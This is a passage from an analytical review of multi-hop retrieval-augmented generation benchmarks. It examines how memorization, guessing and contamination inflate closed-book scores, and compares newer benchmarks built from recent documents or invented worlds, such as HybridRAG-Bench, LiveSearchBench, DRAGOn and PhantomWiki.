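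Guessing is an even bigger problem with the news benchmark, MultiHop-RAG. Llama-3-8B scores 49.0% on it without documents. That score can't come mostly from memory, because the articles are from late 2023 and Meta gives March 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff.

Retrieval still adds a lot on all three Wikipedia benchmarks if the search is good enough. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.6 without retrieval and 73.7 with GRASP's search agent, a gain of 34 points. The agent's gain was 33 points on MuSiQue and 24 on HotpotQA. Plain RAG lowered the 2WikiMultiHopQA score to 36.1, so the benchmark can look useless for testing retrieval when the search is weak.

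*GRASP* attributes HotpotQA's high closed-book score to the dataset's wide circulation and its use of general Wikipedia knowledge. That may be right, but 2WikiMultiHopQA has nearly the same closed-book score and gains much more from retrieval.

Memory may also hide the differences between retrieval systems. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks* reports that four systems, three of which use graphs or similar structures, scored within 3% of each other on HotpotQA when GPT-5 wrote the answers. With either Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 9 points, or seven questions out of 74. Replacing the names in the questions and documents with unfamiliar ones widened the gap to 18 points for GPT-5 and 16 for Gemini, but only to 11 for Claude. The wider gaps suggest that memory was hiding differences, but this evidence comes mainly from two models and a small sample.

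### Filtering out the questions that models can answer

Some benchmark designers run a closed-book test before release and drop the questions that models get right. In *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) wrote 1,604 questions about 24 long case files from criminal, medical and financial investigations. They gave each question to GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash without the case file, and dropped it if at least two of the three answered correctly. This removed 190 questions, or 11.8%.

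The case files are invented, so the models can't have memorized anything about them. Moharir and colleagues therefore call the dropped questions "priors-guessable". Their result gives a rough idea of how many questions a closed-book filter can remove when there is no contamination.

Chance alone could account for a figure of this size. If three models each guess at random among n options, the probability that at least two are right is

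$$3\left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) + \left(\frac{1}{n}\right)^3$$

If models guessed at random, the filter would remove about 16% of questions with four options and 50% of questions with two. Models don't guess at random, and RECON also has questions without options, which are much harder to guess. But if the same filter were applied to HotpotQA, it would remove many yes-or-no questions that no model remembers.

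Filters also go out of date, as MuSiQue's Longformer filter did once stronger models arrived. Removing the questions that current models can answer without retrieval also leaves a more obscure set, which is no longer typical of what people ask.

RECON at least shows that questions can stay hard when models can't answer them from memory. After filtering, none of the 16 systems tested got more than 22.4% right. When Moharir and colleagues gave models the underlying graph of facts instead of the case file, accuracy rose only to 54.6%. On questions that asked them to reconstruct a chain of evidence, models with the graph correctly answered all those with three or four steps but only half of those with ten.

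### Three Qwen models and a date in March 2024

If models answer from memory, a model with a later knowledge cutoff should know more of the answers. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with film and sports questions from CRAG, a benchmark developed in March 2024. The researchers gave three of Alibaba's Qwen models the questions without documents and averaged the results over five runs. They also looked separately at questions about fast-changing facts, such as which film Denis Villeneuve worked on most recently. The two older models answered *Dune* (2021), and the newest answered *Dune: Part Two* (2024).

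| Questions | Qwen2-72B (June 2023) | Qwen2.5-72B (October 2023) | Qwen3-32B (mid-2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film, all | 24.42% | 34.27% | 43.86% |
| Sports, all | 16.17% | 23.78% | 32.71% |
| Film, fast-changing | 5.38% | 15.58% | 22.31% |
| Sports, fast-changing | 3.79% | 11.56% | 27.39% |

The scores clearly rise with the cutoff, but the later models were also trained on far more text, so they should know more about old films as well as new ones. They may also be better models in general.

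Lin and colleagues argue that general ability improved too little to explain the results. Between the oldest and newest model, the score on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, rose by 6.7%, while accuracy on the film questions rose by 79.6%. However, LMArena scores have no meaningful zero, so percentage changes in them mean very little. The newest model's lead of 84 points implies that it would win about 62% of votes against the oldest, which is a real improvement. On the other general test, Lin and colleagues list a rise of 4.4% between the first two models, but this is the difference in percentage points (43.59 to 47.98). The relative increase, which they use for the film and sports results, is 10%.

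Comparing the change from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 with the change from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 better isolates the effect of the training cutoff. The training data for Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 ends before the questions were written, while Qwen3's extends past that date. If the cutoff matters most, the second change should be larger than the first, especially for fast-changing facts.

| Questions | Rise from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 | Rise from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 |
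|---|---|---|
| Film, all | 9.9 points | 9.6 points |
| Sports, all | 7.6 points | 8.9 points |
| Film, fast-changing | 10.2 points | 6.7 points |
| Sports, fast-changing | 7.8 points | 15.8 points |

Only the fast-changing sports questions clearly fit the pattern expected from a later cutoff, which makes sense because the cutoff should matter most when answers go out of date quickly. For film, the first improvement was at least as large as the second, even though it came with a cutoff only four months later. Most of that first improvement probably came from more training data or a better model.

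The experiment is therefore good evidence that closed-book scores rise from one generation of models to the next, which is enough to make an old benchmark a worse test of retrieval. It is weaker evidence that later training cutoffs cause the rise. It also can't show whether a model learned the facts or saw the benchmark's questions during training, because Qwen3 may have seen CRAG's questions if they were online by mid-2024. Lin and colleagues try to avoid this problem in their own benchmark by using recent research papers.

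### Changing the facts

A closed-book score shows what a model can answer from memory, but the model may still use documents when it is given them. *LastingBench* tests whether it does by changing the documents so that the remembered answer becomes wrong.

It first looks for questions that may have leaked, using the closed-book test and two other signs. One is that the model still gives the original answer after the question has been changed to mean the opposite. Claude 3 Haiku did this on 40% of HotpotQA questions and GPT-4o on 18%. The other is that the model fails when the question is reworded but keeps the same meaning.

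Rewording is an unreliable test of memory. It lowered GPT-4o's score on HotpotQA from 69% to 57% but raised Phi-4's score on 2WikiMultiHopQA from 63% to 80%. As the paper describes its algorithm, any one of the three signs marks a question as leaked, so a wrong answer to the reworded version is enough. This may be why the method flagged 61% of MuSiQue, more than twice the highest closed-book score in the table above.

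For each flagged question, a reasoning model works out the answer step by step, and the system uses that reasoning to find the passages containing the evidence. A language model then writes several new versions of those passages with a different fact in place of the original, such as Mars instead of Dubai. To choose between them, the system calculates

$$\text{PPL}(q) - \text{PPL}(q \mid C')$$

where q is the question, C′ is the new passage, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The paper treats the highest value as the strongest contradiction of what the model knows. But a high value only means that the question is less surprising after reading the passage, which could happen because the passage repeats the question's words.

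GPT-4o's scores fell on all three benchmarks:

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 41% | 35% | 27% |
| Original documents | 69% | 72% | 51% |
| Rewritten documents | 45% | 55% | 39% |

These drops are about half the size of the closed-book scores. So even if memory caused the entire drop, GPT-4o must often have read the new answer correctly when it could have recalled the old one.

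Memory may not explain all of GPT-4o's 24-point fall on HotpotQA. When the researchers used a random alternative answer instead of the strongest contradiction, its score still fell to 49%, so choosing the contradiction carefully accounts for only 4 of the 24 points. Memory is misleading in both versions, so comparing them can't separate its effect from that of clumsy rewriting. The researchers would need a third version that rewrites the same passages but keeps the original answer. Without it, some of the fall could come from documents that no longer agree with each other, for instance if one passage puts a building on Mars and another still has it in Dubai.

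The rewriting may also make some questions easier. Qwen2.5-7B's score on MuSiQue rose from 23% to 33%, perhaps because the new passages state the answer more plainly than the old ones.

### Searching, or checking a guess

Agents that choose their own searches can also guess an answer from memory and then search for something to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp* presents three pieces of evidence that they do this.

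Closed-book scores on BrowseComp go up to 44.5%. Another experiment used a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, from which every document supporting the right answer had been removed. The agents could still search, but they could find only irrelevant or misleading documents. Six models averaged 26.1% closed-book and 6.2% when searching this collection. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

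The researchers conclude that the agents use search mainly to confirm their own ideas. They could be right, but a careful agent might also do worse in this test, because searching for support and finding only documents that point to other answers gives it some reason to doubt its guess. A model that relied on memory alone would have ignored the documents and kept its closed-book score.

The third piece of evidence is more direct. The researchers traced whether each search query's key information first appeared in a retrieved document or in the model's own reasoning. For every model, more than half of the queries came from its own reasoning, and the share passed 60% late in the search. When an agent did retrieve a document that supported the answer, it used that evidence within the next three rounds less than a third of the time. Some of the queries that came from the model's reasoning may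 be reasonable guesses rather than memories, but the agents weren't just following leads from one document to the next, as a bridge question is supposed to require.

To prevent models from answering from memory, the researchers had people write 335 new questions. Each depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built, but not on major news that models might pick up quickly. No model got more than 2% right without tools. People found the new questions about as hard as BrowseComp's, solving 31% of them compared with 30% on BrowseComp.

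All 11 models did worse on the new questions in LiveBrowseComp. Their average scores over four attempts ranged from 51.4 to 77.3 on BrowseComp and from 28.0 to 43.2 on LiveBrowseComp. The drop of roughly 25 to 40 points given in the paper holds for nine of the models, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 23 points and DeepSeek v3.2 lost 14.

On this measure, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the two models from the worked example, scored almost the same on BrowseComp, at 60.4 and 61.4. DeepSeek, which gained more from tools, did much better on LiveBrowseComp, where the models had to find the answers. It scored 38.3, compared with 28.0 for MiniMax.

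The overall ranking changed less than this pair suggests. GPT-5.4, Seed 2.0 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the top three places on both benchmarks. The rank correlation between the two was 0.74, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, a small difference with only 11 models. The older benchmark is therefore still a fair guide to which agents are better, even though it greatly overstates how well they search for unfamiliar facts.

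### Knowing the facts and answering the question

Defenders of the older benchmarks can reply that knowing single facts isn't enough to answer a question that combines them. A model might know where Alhandra was born and which district that town is in, and still fail to put the two together.

The closed-book scores are compatible with this reply, but they don't settle it. Suppose a model knows each fact with probability p, independently of the others, and always combines the facts it knows. It would answer a question with k hops with probability p^k. The MuSiQue sample used in GRASP has 518 two-hop questions, 316 three-hop questions and 166 four-hop questions, so the expected score is

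$$0.518\,p^2 + 0.316\,p^3 + 0.166\,p^4$$

If p is 0.5, this comes to 17.9%, almost exactly Gemini 3 Flash's closed-book score of 17.8%. But the model would get about the same score if it knew 80% of the facts and combined them only a third of the time. It could also have guessed some answers or linked the question directly to the answer.

Asking for each fact separately and then asking the whole question would help tell these apart. MuSiQue supplies the separate steps, so this would be easy. Bhuiya and colleagues ran a similar test with documents supplied, and Llama-2-13B sometimes answered the parts correctly but got the whole question wrong, though it is a small model from 2023.

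In practice, obscure facts do more than extra hops to stop models from answering from memory. Dammu and colleagues also tested models on SimpleQA, a set of single-fact questions that its makers chose because GPT-4 models got them wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 24.0% of these without documents, compared with 57.4% of HotpotQA. Part of HotpotQA's higher score comes from yes-or-no guesses and from questions that need only one fact. Even so, joining two well-known facts in a question doesn't ensure that a model needs to retrieve them.

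A model that answers by combining two remembered facts has done some multi-hop reasoning, so the question may still be a reasonable test of reasoning even though it doesn't test retrieval. If the model remembers the answer itself, the question tests neither. A closed-book score does not distinguish between these two cases.

The closed-book test can also miss memorization when a model has memorized only some of the facts a question requires. Suppose a model can name Vila Franca de Xira as Alhandra's birthplace without searching, but can't name the town's district. It fails the closed-book test, so a filter would keep the question. With a search tool, it can look up the town and find the district in one search. Its correct answer would add to the measured gain from retrieval, even though the model never had to search for the bridge entity, which was the hard part for plain RAG. Agents on BrowseComp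 get most of their queries from their own reasoning, so this probably happens often.

Partial memory can also make a system worse. *GRASP* reports a manual review of 50 of its agent's mistakes on MuSiQue, which found that one recurring cause was the model overriding the retrieved evidence with its prior knowledge.

To rule out partial memory, researchers would have to test the model closed-book on each linking fact as well as on the whole question, or use facts it can't have seen.

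## Benchmarks built from documents newer than the model

The simplest source of facts that a model can't have seen is text written after its training ended. Lin and colleagues, who ran the experiment with three Qwen models, built the benchmark HybridRAG-Bench from recent research papers. When those papers get old, anyone can rebuild the benchmark by running the same program on newer ones.

### From new papers to questions

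The program works in four stages:

1. It downloads papers on a chosen subject and from a chosen range of dates from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, governance and policy, and bioinformatics. They picked dates after the models' knowledge cutoffs, but they don't give the dates.
2. A tool called EvoKG uses a language model to extract a graph of entities and relations from the papers. It merges different names for the same thing, and when papers disagree it keeps each version with a confidence score.
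3. The program picks a path through the graph and collects the passages that support each step. A language model then writes a question whose answer is the last entity on the path, or declines if the evidence is too thin.
4. A language model checks that the evidence is enough to answer the question and that the answer follows from it. The program also removes questions that make sense only next to their source, such as those that mention "this paper".

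As an invented example, suppose one new paper introduces a robot-training method called Heron and tests it on a set of tasks called Mudflat. Another paper mentions that a lab in Zurich created Mudflat. The graph would then contain this path:

$$\text{Heron} \xrightarrow{\text{tested on}} \text{Mudflat} \xrightarrow{\text{created by}} \text{Zurich lab}$$

The question could be "Who created the tasks that Heron's designers tested it on?" This question doesn't mention Mudflat by name, so plain RAG has the same trouble with it as with the question about Alhandra's birthplace.

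Lin and colleagues make their "difficult" multi-hop questions by favouring paths through well-connected entities, where a system has more wrong relations it could follow. If Mudflat had 50 relations, for example, a system that reached it from Heron would have 49 others to choose from.

The benchmark has 2,869 questions, about a third of them multi-hop. Three people reviewed 100 questions on each subject and judged 96% of the questions answerable and 92% of the answers correct. They also confirmed that every multi-hop question in the sample needed several steps. But Yang and colleagues had also relied on reading a sample when they estimated that 6% of HotpotQA's questions could be answered from one paragraph. Withholding one supporting passage at a time, as Trivedi and colleagues did, would be a stronger test.

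### What models can answer without the papers

When asked directly and without documents, the seven models in the study scored between 20% and 44%. Little of this seems to come from memory of the papers. Qwen3-VL's knowledge cutoff is about two years later than Qwen2.5-72B's, but it scored only about one point higher on each subject when both models reasoned step by step. On the older film and sports questions, a model with a cutoff less than a year later than another's had scored nine or ten points higher.

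The scores depend heavily on the type of question. The table gives results, in percent, for Qwen2.5-72B on the reinforcement learning papers. EvoReasoner is the graph-based system that did best with this model.

| Type | Questions | No documents | No documents, step by step | Plain RAG | EvoReasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 249 | 21.2 | 25.2 | 53.6 | 71.8 |
| Single-hop with a condition, such as a year | 139 | 20.3 | 29.4 | 67.6 | 75.5 |
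| Multi-hop | 165 | 16.4 | 25.9 | 41.8 | 65.9 |
| Difficult multi-hop | 149 | 17.7 | 23.8 | 29.3 | 53.5 |
| Counterfactual | 114 | 68.1 | 87.0 | 48.5 | 88.3 |
| Open-ended | 47 | 46.0 | 50.6 | 85.1 | 90.8 |
| All | 863 | 27.1 | 35.3 | 50.4 | 71.3 |

A counterfactual question changes one part of a path and asks what would follow, such as how Heron's results might differ on another set of tasks. The program calls for cautious answers to these questions, so a model with general knowledge of the field can often guess an acceptable one, even when the documents are too new for it to remember the answer. Qwen2.5-72B gave acceptable answers 68% of the time, and 87% when it reasoned step by step. DeepSeek V3.2, however, fell from 78% to 69% with step-by-step reasoning.

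Retrieved text can make these answers worse. Plain RAG lowered Qwen2.5-72B's score on counterfactual questions to 48.5% and DeepSeek's to 16.4%. Lin and colleagues noticed that models often replied "I don't know" when given only the graph's facts about the entities in the question. Plain RAG probably had a similar effect.

This distorts the overall scores. With DeepSeek on the governance papers, plain RAG scored 41.8% and the model without documents scored 43.6%, the only one of the 21 combinations of model and subject in which plain RAG did worse. Without the counterfactual questions, which make up 18% of that set, plain RAG leads by about 48% to 34%. Lin and colleagues conclude that adding a question's nearest graph facts can introduce harmful noise, because doing so lowered Qwen2.5-72B's score on the reinforcement learning papers from 27.1% to 22.7%. Without the counterfactual questions,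 adding those facts raises the score from 20.8% to 24.9%.

Some multi-hop answers are also easy to guess, perhaps because they are well-known algorithms or institutions. On the bioinformatics papers, Qwen2.5-72B answered 7.4% of ordinary multi-hop questions without documents but 16.8% of difficult ones. Well-connected entities tend to be famous, so building questions from paths through them can make the answers easier to guess. It also makes the search harder, since plain RAG answered 34.7% of ordinary questions but only 22.1% of difficult ones. Retrieval therefore added 27 percentage points on ordinary questions and only 5 on difficult ones.

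A closed-book filter like the one in RECON would remove many of the guessable questions, but none of the four stages includes one.

### HippoRAG 2's two scores

The next table compares systems on the reinforcement learning papers, again in percent.

| System | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 27.1 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 30.4 |
| Plain RAG | 50.4 | 47.3 | 43.7 | 49.7 |
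| HippoRAG 2 | 37.7 | 56.1 | 62.4 | 57.6 |
| LightRAG | 59.2 | 58.8 | 70.3 | 69.4 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG | 69.1 | 63.9 | 70.9 | 74.2 |
| EvoReasoner | 71.3 | 66.8 | 75.7 | 62.8 |

These figures come from the final version of the study, published in August 2026. In the February preprint, Lin and colleagues reported a score of 19.5% for HippoRAG 2 with Qwen2.5-72B, which was surprising because the system had beaten plain RAG by 10 points on complex questions about novels. The final version raises the score to 37.7%, but its breakdown by question type still averages 19.5%, so that table seems to contain the old numbers.

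Even the corrected score is unusual, because HippoRAG 2 beat plain RAG in 14 of the 21 combinations, including every one with DeepSeek or a Llama model. The preprint's 19.5% is therefore poor evidence about graph-based RAG in general.

Microsoft's GraphRAG leads plain RAG by 17 to 27 points in the table, far more than in most earlier comparisons. This favors graph-based systems, but the lead may not come mainly from following chains of facts. With Qwen2.5-72B, EvoReasoner leads plain RAG by 24 points on both kinds of multi-hop question and by 18 on plain single-hop ones. Its largest lead, 40 points, is on counterfactual questions, which the model answered almost as well without any documents. Those questions make up 13% of the set but account for about a quarter of EvoReasoner's overall lead.

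### One paper behind the graph and the winner

EvoReasoner turns a question into several alternative plans, follows each plan through a graph, and takes a weighted vote among the answers. *Temporal Reasoning over Evolving Knowledge Graphs* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced it together with EvoKG, the tool that builds HybridRAG-Bench's graph. Four of that paper's five authors also worked on the benchmark.

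The questions therefore come from paths in the kind of graph that EvoReasoner is designed to follow, while plain RAG has only the text. This probably helps EvoReasoner, but a ready-made graph doesn't guarantee a higher score than plain RAG. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, two older systems that also follow relations in a graph, scored 44.5% and 43.1% with Qwen2.5-72B on the reinforcement learning papers, below plain RAG.

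EvoReasoner came first in 14 of the 21 combinations. LightRAG or Microsoft's GraphRAG, which build their own graphs from the text, came first in the other seven. With Qwen3-VL, GraphRAG beat EvoReasoner on all three subjects, by 3 to 17 points. The shared origin of EvoKG and EvoReasoner can't explain why GraphRAG and LightRAG also did so much better than plain RAG.

Like the questions that Xiang and colleagues generated from a graph, the benchmark can't cover facts that the extraction tool missed. In a separate test on 106 documents, each with 15 human-verified facts, EvoKG recovered 71% of the facts, compared with 47% for the extraction step in Microsoft's GraphRAG. At 71%, EvoKG would capture only about half of the two-step paths in a text if its misses were independent. Lin and colleagues take the 71% as a sign that the benchmark is hard because of retrieval and reasoning, not because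 of a poor graph. But extraction tools probably miss the facts that authors state least plainly, in which case the benchmark leaves out some of the hardest text.

### Old facts in new documents

A paper from last month still describes standard algorithms and datasets that are years old. If Mudflat were one of them, a model might remember who created it, and the second hop would not require information newer than the model.

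He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu*, measured how often this happens in fact-checking. They collected 901 claims from the last three months of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-check of each one from memory. They then compared the evidence in each model's article with the evidence that professional fact-checkers had used:

$$s = \frac{1}{|E|}\,\max_{\text{pairings}} \sum_{(\tilde{e},\, e)} f(\tilde{e}, e)$$

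Here E is the fact-checkers' set of evidence, and f is the similarity between one piece of the model's evidence, ẽ, and one piece of theirs, e. Each piece can belong to only one pair. If the fact-checkers used four pieces of evidence and the model matched three of them with a similarity of 0.9 each, the score would be 2.7 / 4, or about 0.68. He and colleagues flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if it scored 0.6 or above when they measured similarity in meaning.

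Between 17% and 29% of the claims were flagged. Many of these could be checked using public facts from before the cutoff, either directly or by combining several facts. Contamination raised the models' scores by up to 11 points.

The method is approximate. Its labels matched human judgements on 76% to 82% of a sample, depending on the similarity measure, and a model may generate false evidence that resembles real evidence. Two of the six models also have unknown training cutoffs, so some claims may predate them. Still, if the true share is close to the reported figures, a recent date does not rule out memory.

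*Test of Time* (2025) raises a different doubt, about questions that a language model writes. It tested eight models on such questions from arXiv papers spanning 26 months, and scores didn't drop for papers published after the models' cutoffs. Scores on fill-in-the-blank questions from the same papers did drop after the cutoffs. Having a language model rephrase older questions, without changing their solutions, also removed a drop that others had reported.

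HybridRAG-Bench also uses a language model to write questions from arXiv papers, so its date window may matter less than its designers assume. They could test this by running the same program on papers from 2020 and comparing how well models score on the two sets of questions without documents.

*LiveSearchBench* (2025) makes this kind of comparison. Its program compares two copies of Wikidata made three months apart and uses templates to turn new or changed facts into questions. One batch of 300 questions covers changes from late 2021, and another covers May to August 2025. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over three levels of difficulty.

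| Model | 2021 facts, no documents | 2021 facts, plain RAG | 2025 facts, no documents | 2025 facts, plain RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.0 | 26.7 | 3.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11.7 | 36.3 | 2.8 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.0 | 40.3 | 6.1 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9 | 52.8 | 7.0 | 26.6 |

When models answered without documents, newer facts lowered their scores by 62% to 81%, so using recent facts can greatly reduce how often models answer from memory. The remaining scores of 3% to 7% are also far below those on HybridRAG-Bench, though the models here are smaller and the marking is stricter.

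The paper also reports that retrieval helps more with the 2025 facts, which is true in relative terms, but the gain in points was smaller for all three Qwen models. For the largest, it fell from 32 points to 20. New facts are harder to retrieve as well as to recall because fewer documents mention them. The paper gives a similar explanation for why the simplest 2025 questions were sometimes harder than those with several conditions. A low score on recent facts may therefore reflect sparse coverage in the search index as well as weak reasoning.

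A model can also sometimes answer a question about a new fact using only old ones. In one example, the question is which footballer has played for Real Madrid, Juventus and Al Nassr. The program checks that only one player in Wikidata fits, and a harder version replaces Al Nassr with "a Saudi Arabian club" and adds Manchester United. Even if Cristiano Ronaldo's move to Al Nassr were the new fact, a model with no information about it could guess him from his earlier clubs. The Kaiser Ventures question in HotpotQA had the same weakness.

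### Keeping a benchmark new

Limiting questions to recent events works only until someone trains a model on later text. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) introduced more than 10,000 multi-hop questions, based on Wikipedia, about events in 2024. Those events were new to the models it tested, but GPT-5.2 has a later cutoff, which He and colleagues list as August 2025. Each question also has four options, so random guessing gets about a quarter of them right however recent the events are.

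HybridRAG-Bench will also become outdated as newer models are released. Its papers must date from before the February 2026 preprint, and its questions are public, so a model with a later cutoff may have seen both. Lin and colleagues propose rerunning the program on newer papers. The number of tokens EvoKG uses rises roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so the cost of a new edition is fairly predictable.

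Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues (2025) describe in *DRAGOn* how to renew a benchmark regularly. Their programs collect Russian news every day, and a language model extracts triples from it. To keep old facts out, they discard any triple that exactly matches a fact in Wikidata. They also ask two small models each question without documents and drop it if either can answer. Each edition has four types of question, including multi-hop, with 150 of each type.

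One multi-hop example combines two triples about a Chinese carmaker, (FAW, country of origin, China) and (FAW, number of cars sold in 2023, 2139). The question is which country the company that sold 2139 cars in 2023 is located in. Only the sales figure is new, so a model could guess China, or find FAW in an article and supply the country from its training data. Wikidata almost certainly has FAW's country too, but perhaps in different words, which an exact match would miss.

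Reviewers judged 92% to 96% of the answers correct in the April to June editions. However, only 76% to 80% of the questions had a single possible answer, so the benchmark could mark some correct answers wrong. *LiveSearchBench* avoids part of this problem by querying Wikidata for other answers, although Wikidata is incomplete.

Benchmarks have been renewed automatically since at least 2024, when *AntiLeakBench* generated single-hop and multi-hop questions, without human labour, from facts that changed after a model's cutoff. More recent benchmarks still differ in how much human work they require.

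| Benchmark | Source | Who or what writes the questions | Safeguard besides recent dates | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridRAG-Bench | Research papers | Language model | No closed-book filter | Reviewing a sample |
| LiveSearchBench | Changes to Wikidata | Templates | Uses only new or changed facts | Five researchers reviewed all 600 questions |
| DRAGOn | Russian news | Language model | Drops facts in Wikidata and questions that small models can answer | Reviewing samples and approving results |
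| LiveBrowseComp | Facts from the previous 90 days | People | Avoids major news | Writing every question |

Of these benchmarks, LiveBrowseComp probably takes the most human work to renew, but models could answer almost none of its questions without tools. HybridRAG-Bench takes much less work, but its answers are easier to guess.

New editions also make scores harder to compare, because each one has different questions. Chernogorskii and colleagues number each edition, record which edition each score comes from, and automatically test a selection of standard systems. They keep the correct answers on a private server so that they don't leak into training data. This work needs continuing support, which not every project gets. XFACTA, a fact-checking benchmark whose designers also meant to keep adding new claims, was last updated in August 2025, according to He and colleagues.

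## Benchmarks built on invented worlds

A designer can invent facts instead of waiting for new ones to appear. Invented facts aren't in any earlier text, and a program can make up new ones whenever the old ones leak. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to invent a population, write a short encyclopedia article about each person, and produce questions with answers, all without a language model.

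### From a family tree to an answer key

PhantomWiki builds a world in five steps:

1. It grows family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or a child, until the population reaches a chosen size.
2. It makes pairs of people friends at random, with the same probability for every pair.
3. It gives each person a name, a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies.
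4. It writes an article of about 160 tokens on each person by filling in templates, with sentences like "The hobby of David is birdwatching."
5. It composes questions with a grammar and computes the answers in Prolog, a logic programming language.

The grammar is a set of rules for replacing one phrase with a longer one. For example, "David" can become "the friend of David", which turns "Who is the brother of David?" into "Who is the brother of the friend of David?" The designer can repeat the replacement to make the question as deep as they want.

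Two runs of the program will practically never produce the same world. Among 50 people there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs who could be friends, so there are 2^1225 possible sets of friendships, a number with 369 digits.

One question asks for the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. As the grammar builds this question, it also builds a matching query:

$$\text{hobby}(A, \text{birdwatching}),\quad \text{friend}(A, B),\quad \text{nephew}(B, C)$$

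Prolog finds every A, B and C for whom all three statements are true, and returns each C. The articles mention only immediate relatives, so Prolog also needs a rule for nephews:

$$\text{nephew}(B, C) \;\leftarrow\; \text{sibling}(B, S),\ \text{son}(S, C)$$

The question therefore takes four steps: from the hobby to the birdwatcher, then to the friend, the friend's sibling, and the sibling's son.

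Suppose that Ada and Bruno are the only birdwatchers, and a question asks for the nephews of the birdwatchers' friends. Ada's friends are Carla, whose sister Edith has a son called Felix, and Dev, who has no siblings. Bruno's only friend is Gita, whose brother Hugo has two sons, Ivan and Jon. The correct answer is Felix, Ivan and Jon. PhantomWiki calculates F1 from whole answers instead of words, so a model that names only Felix and Ivan has a precision of 100%, a recall of 67% and an F1 of 80%.

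A reader who follows these chains opens seven articles. Plain RAG can easily find the articles about Ada and Bruno because they contain the word "birdwatching", but Edith's article has nothing in common with the question, just as the passage about Alhandra's birthplace never mentions the footballer.

### Deeper questions and bigger worlds

A designer can set the depth of the questions and the number of articles independently. In a small world, a model can read every article at once, so its score at each depth mostly reflects reasoning. Asking questions of the same depth in a bigger world makes the relevant articles harder to find.

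Gong and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 articles exceed a context window (the amount of text a model can read at once) of 128,000 tokens, and about 3,000 exceed a million. These figures are rough. At 160 tokens per article, it would take 6,250 articles to fill a million tokens. Elsewhere they put 50 articles at about 16,000 tokens, or 320 tokens each. At that length, 3,000 articles would come to about a million tokens, but only 400 would be needed to fill 128,000.

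A system that can fit the whole corpus in its context window doesn't need to search it. The 609 news articles in MultiHop-RAG contain about 1.25 million tokens, and Xiang and colleagues' novels contain 1.13 million. A model with a million-token window could read most of either corpus at once, and a high score would then show little about retrieval. A fixed benchmark can't grow as context windows do, but PhantomWiki can generate a world of 100,000 people in under six minutes on eight processor cores, and a world of a million in about four hours.

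Depth and size aren't fully independent, however. With just over 600 hobbies, a world of 50 people will rarely have more than one or two birdwatchers, but a world of 5,000 should have about eight. A question about the siblings of birdwatchers' friends therefore has more answers in the larger world and takes more work. Gong and colleagues limit their comparison of world sizes to questions of at most ten steps, but this doesn't keep the number of answers constant. Some of the drop they attribute to retrieval may come from the longer answer lists.

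### Scores on PhantomWiki

The table shows F1 scores from early 2025 for worlds of 50, 500 and 5,000 people. In the first method, the prompt contains every article and some worked examples. Plain RAG retrieves four articles. The search agent looks up articles one at a time and decides what to look for next.

| Model | All articles, 50 | All articles, 500 | Plain RAG, 50 | Plain RAG, 500 | Plain RAG, 5,000 | Agent, 50 | Agent, 500 | Agent, 5,000 |
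|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 41.0 | 20.5 | 13.6 | 10.1 | 38.7 | 37.4 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 48.4 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 34.6 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 11.7 | 8.6 | 30.9 | 27.0 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 52.4 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 5.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 |

Scores fall as models read more articles, even when all the articles fit in the context window. Llama's score nearly halves as the world grows from 50 to 500 people. The agents' scores fall much less, and GPT-4o's agent loses less than two points between 50 and 5,000 people. Gong and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's low agent scores to weak tool use, so a low score on the benchmark can also reflect problems other than poor reasoning or retrieval.

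In worlds of 50 people, scores fall steadily as questions require more steps. Models that read everything, and most of the agents, are nearly perfect on the easiest questions. Plain RAG handles one-step questions but scores close to zero from five steps on, while scores for models that read everything get that low at about fifteen. Part of plain RAG's failure comes from its four-article limit, since a reader would open seven articles to answer the birdwatching question. A fairer test would let plain RAG retrieve as many articles as the agent reads.

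Guessing may raise some of the scores. Seventeen of the 50 question templates ask "how many", such as how many brothers someone has, and the answer is often a small number. In later work, members of the same group left these questions out of their training data because a model could earn rewards on them too easily.

Nobody seems to have published a similar table for the leading models of 2026, which would probably do much better. Recent papers have mostly used PhantomWiki for other purposes. *Training a Knowledge Base* (2026) uses a world of 405 people to test a method for organising documents. It also notes that PhantomWiki doesn't label the supporting facts for each question. Researchers therefore can't withhold one fact at a time, as Trivedi and colleagues' probe requires, although Prolog could in principle record which facts it used.

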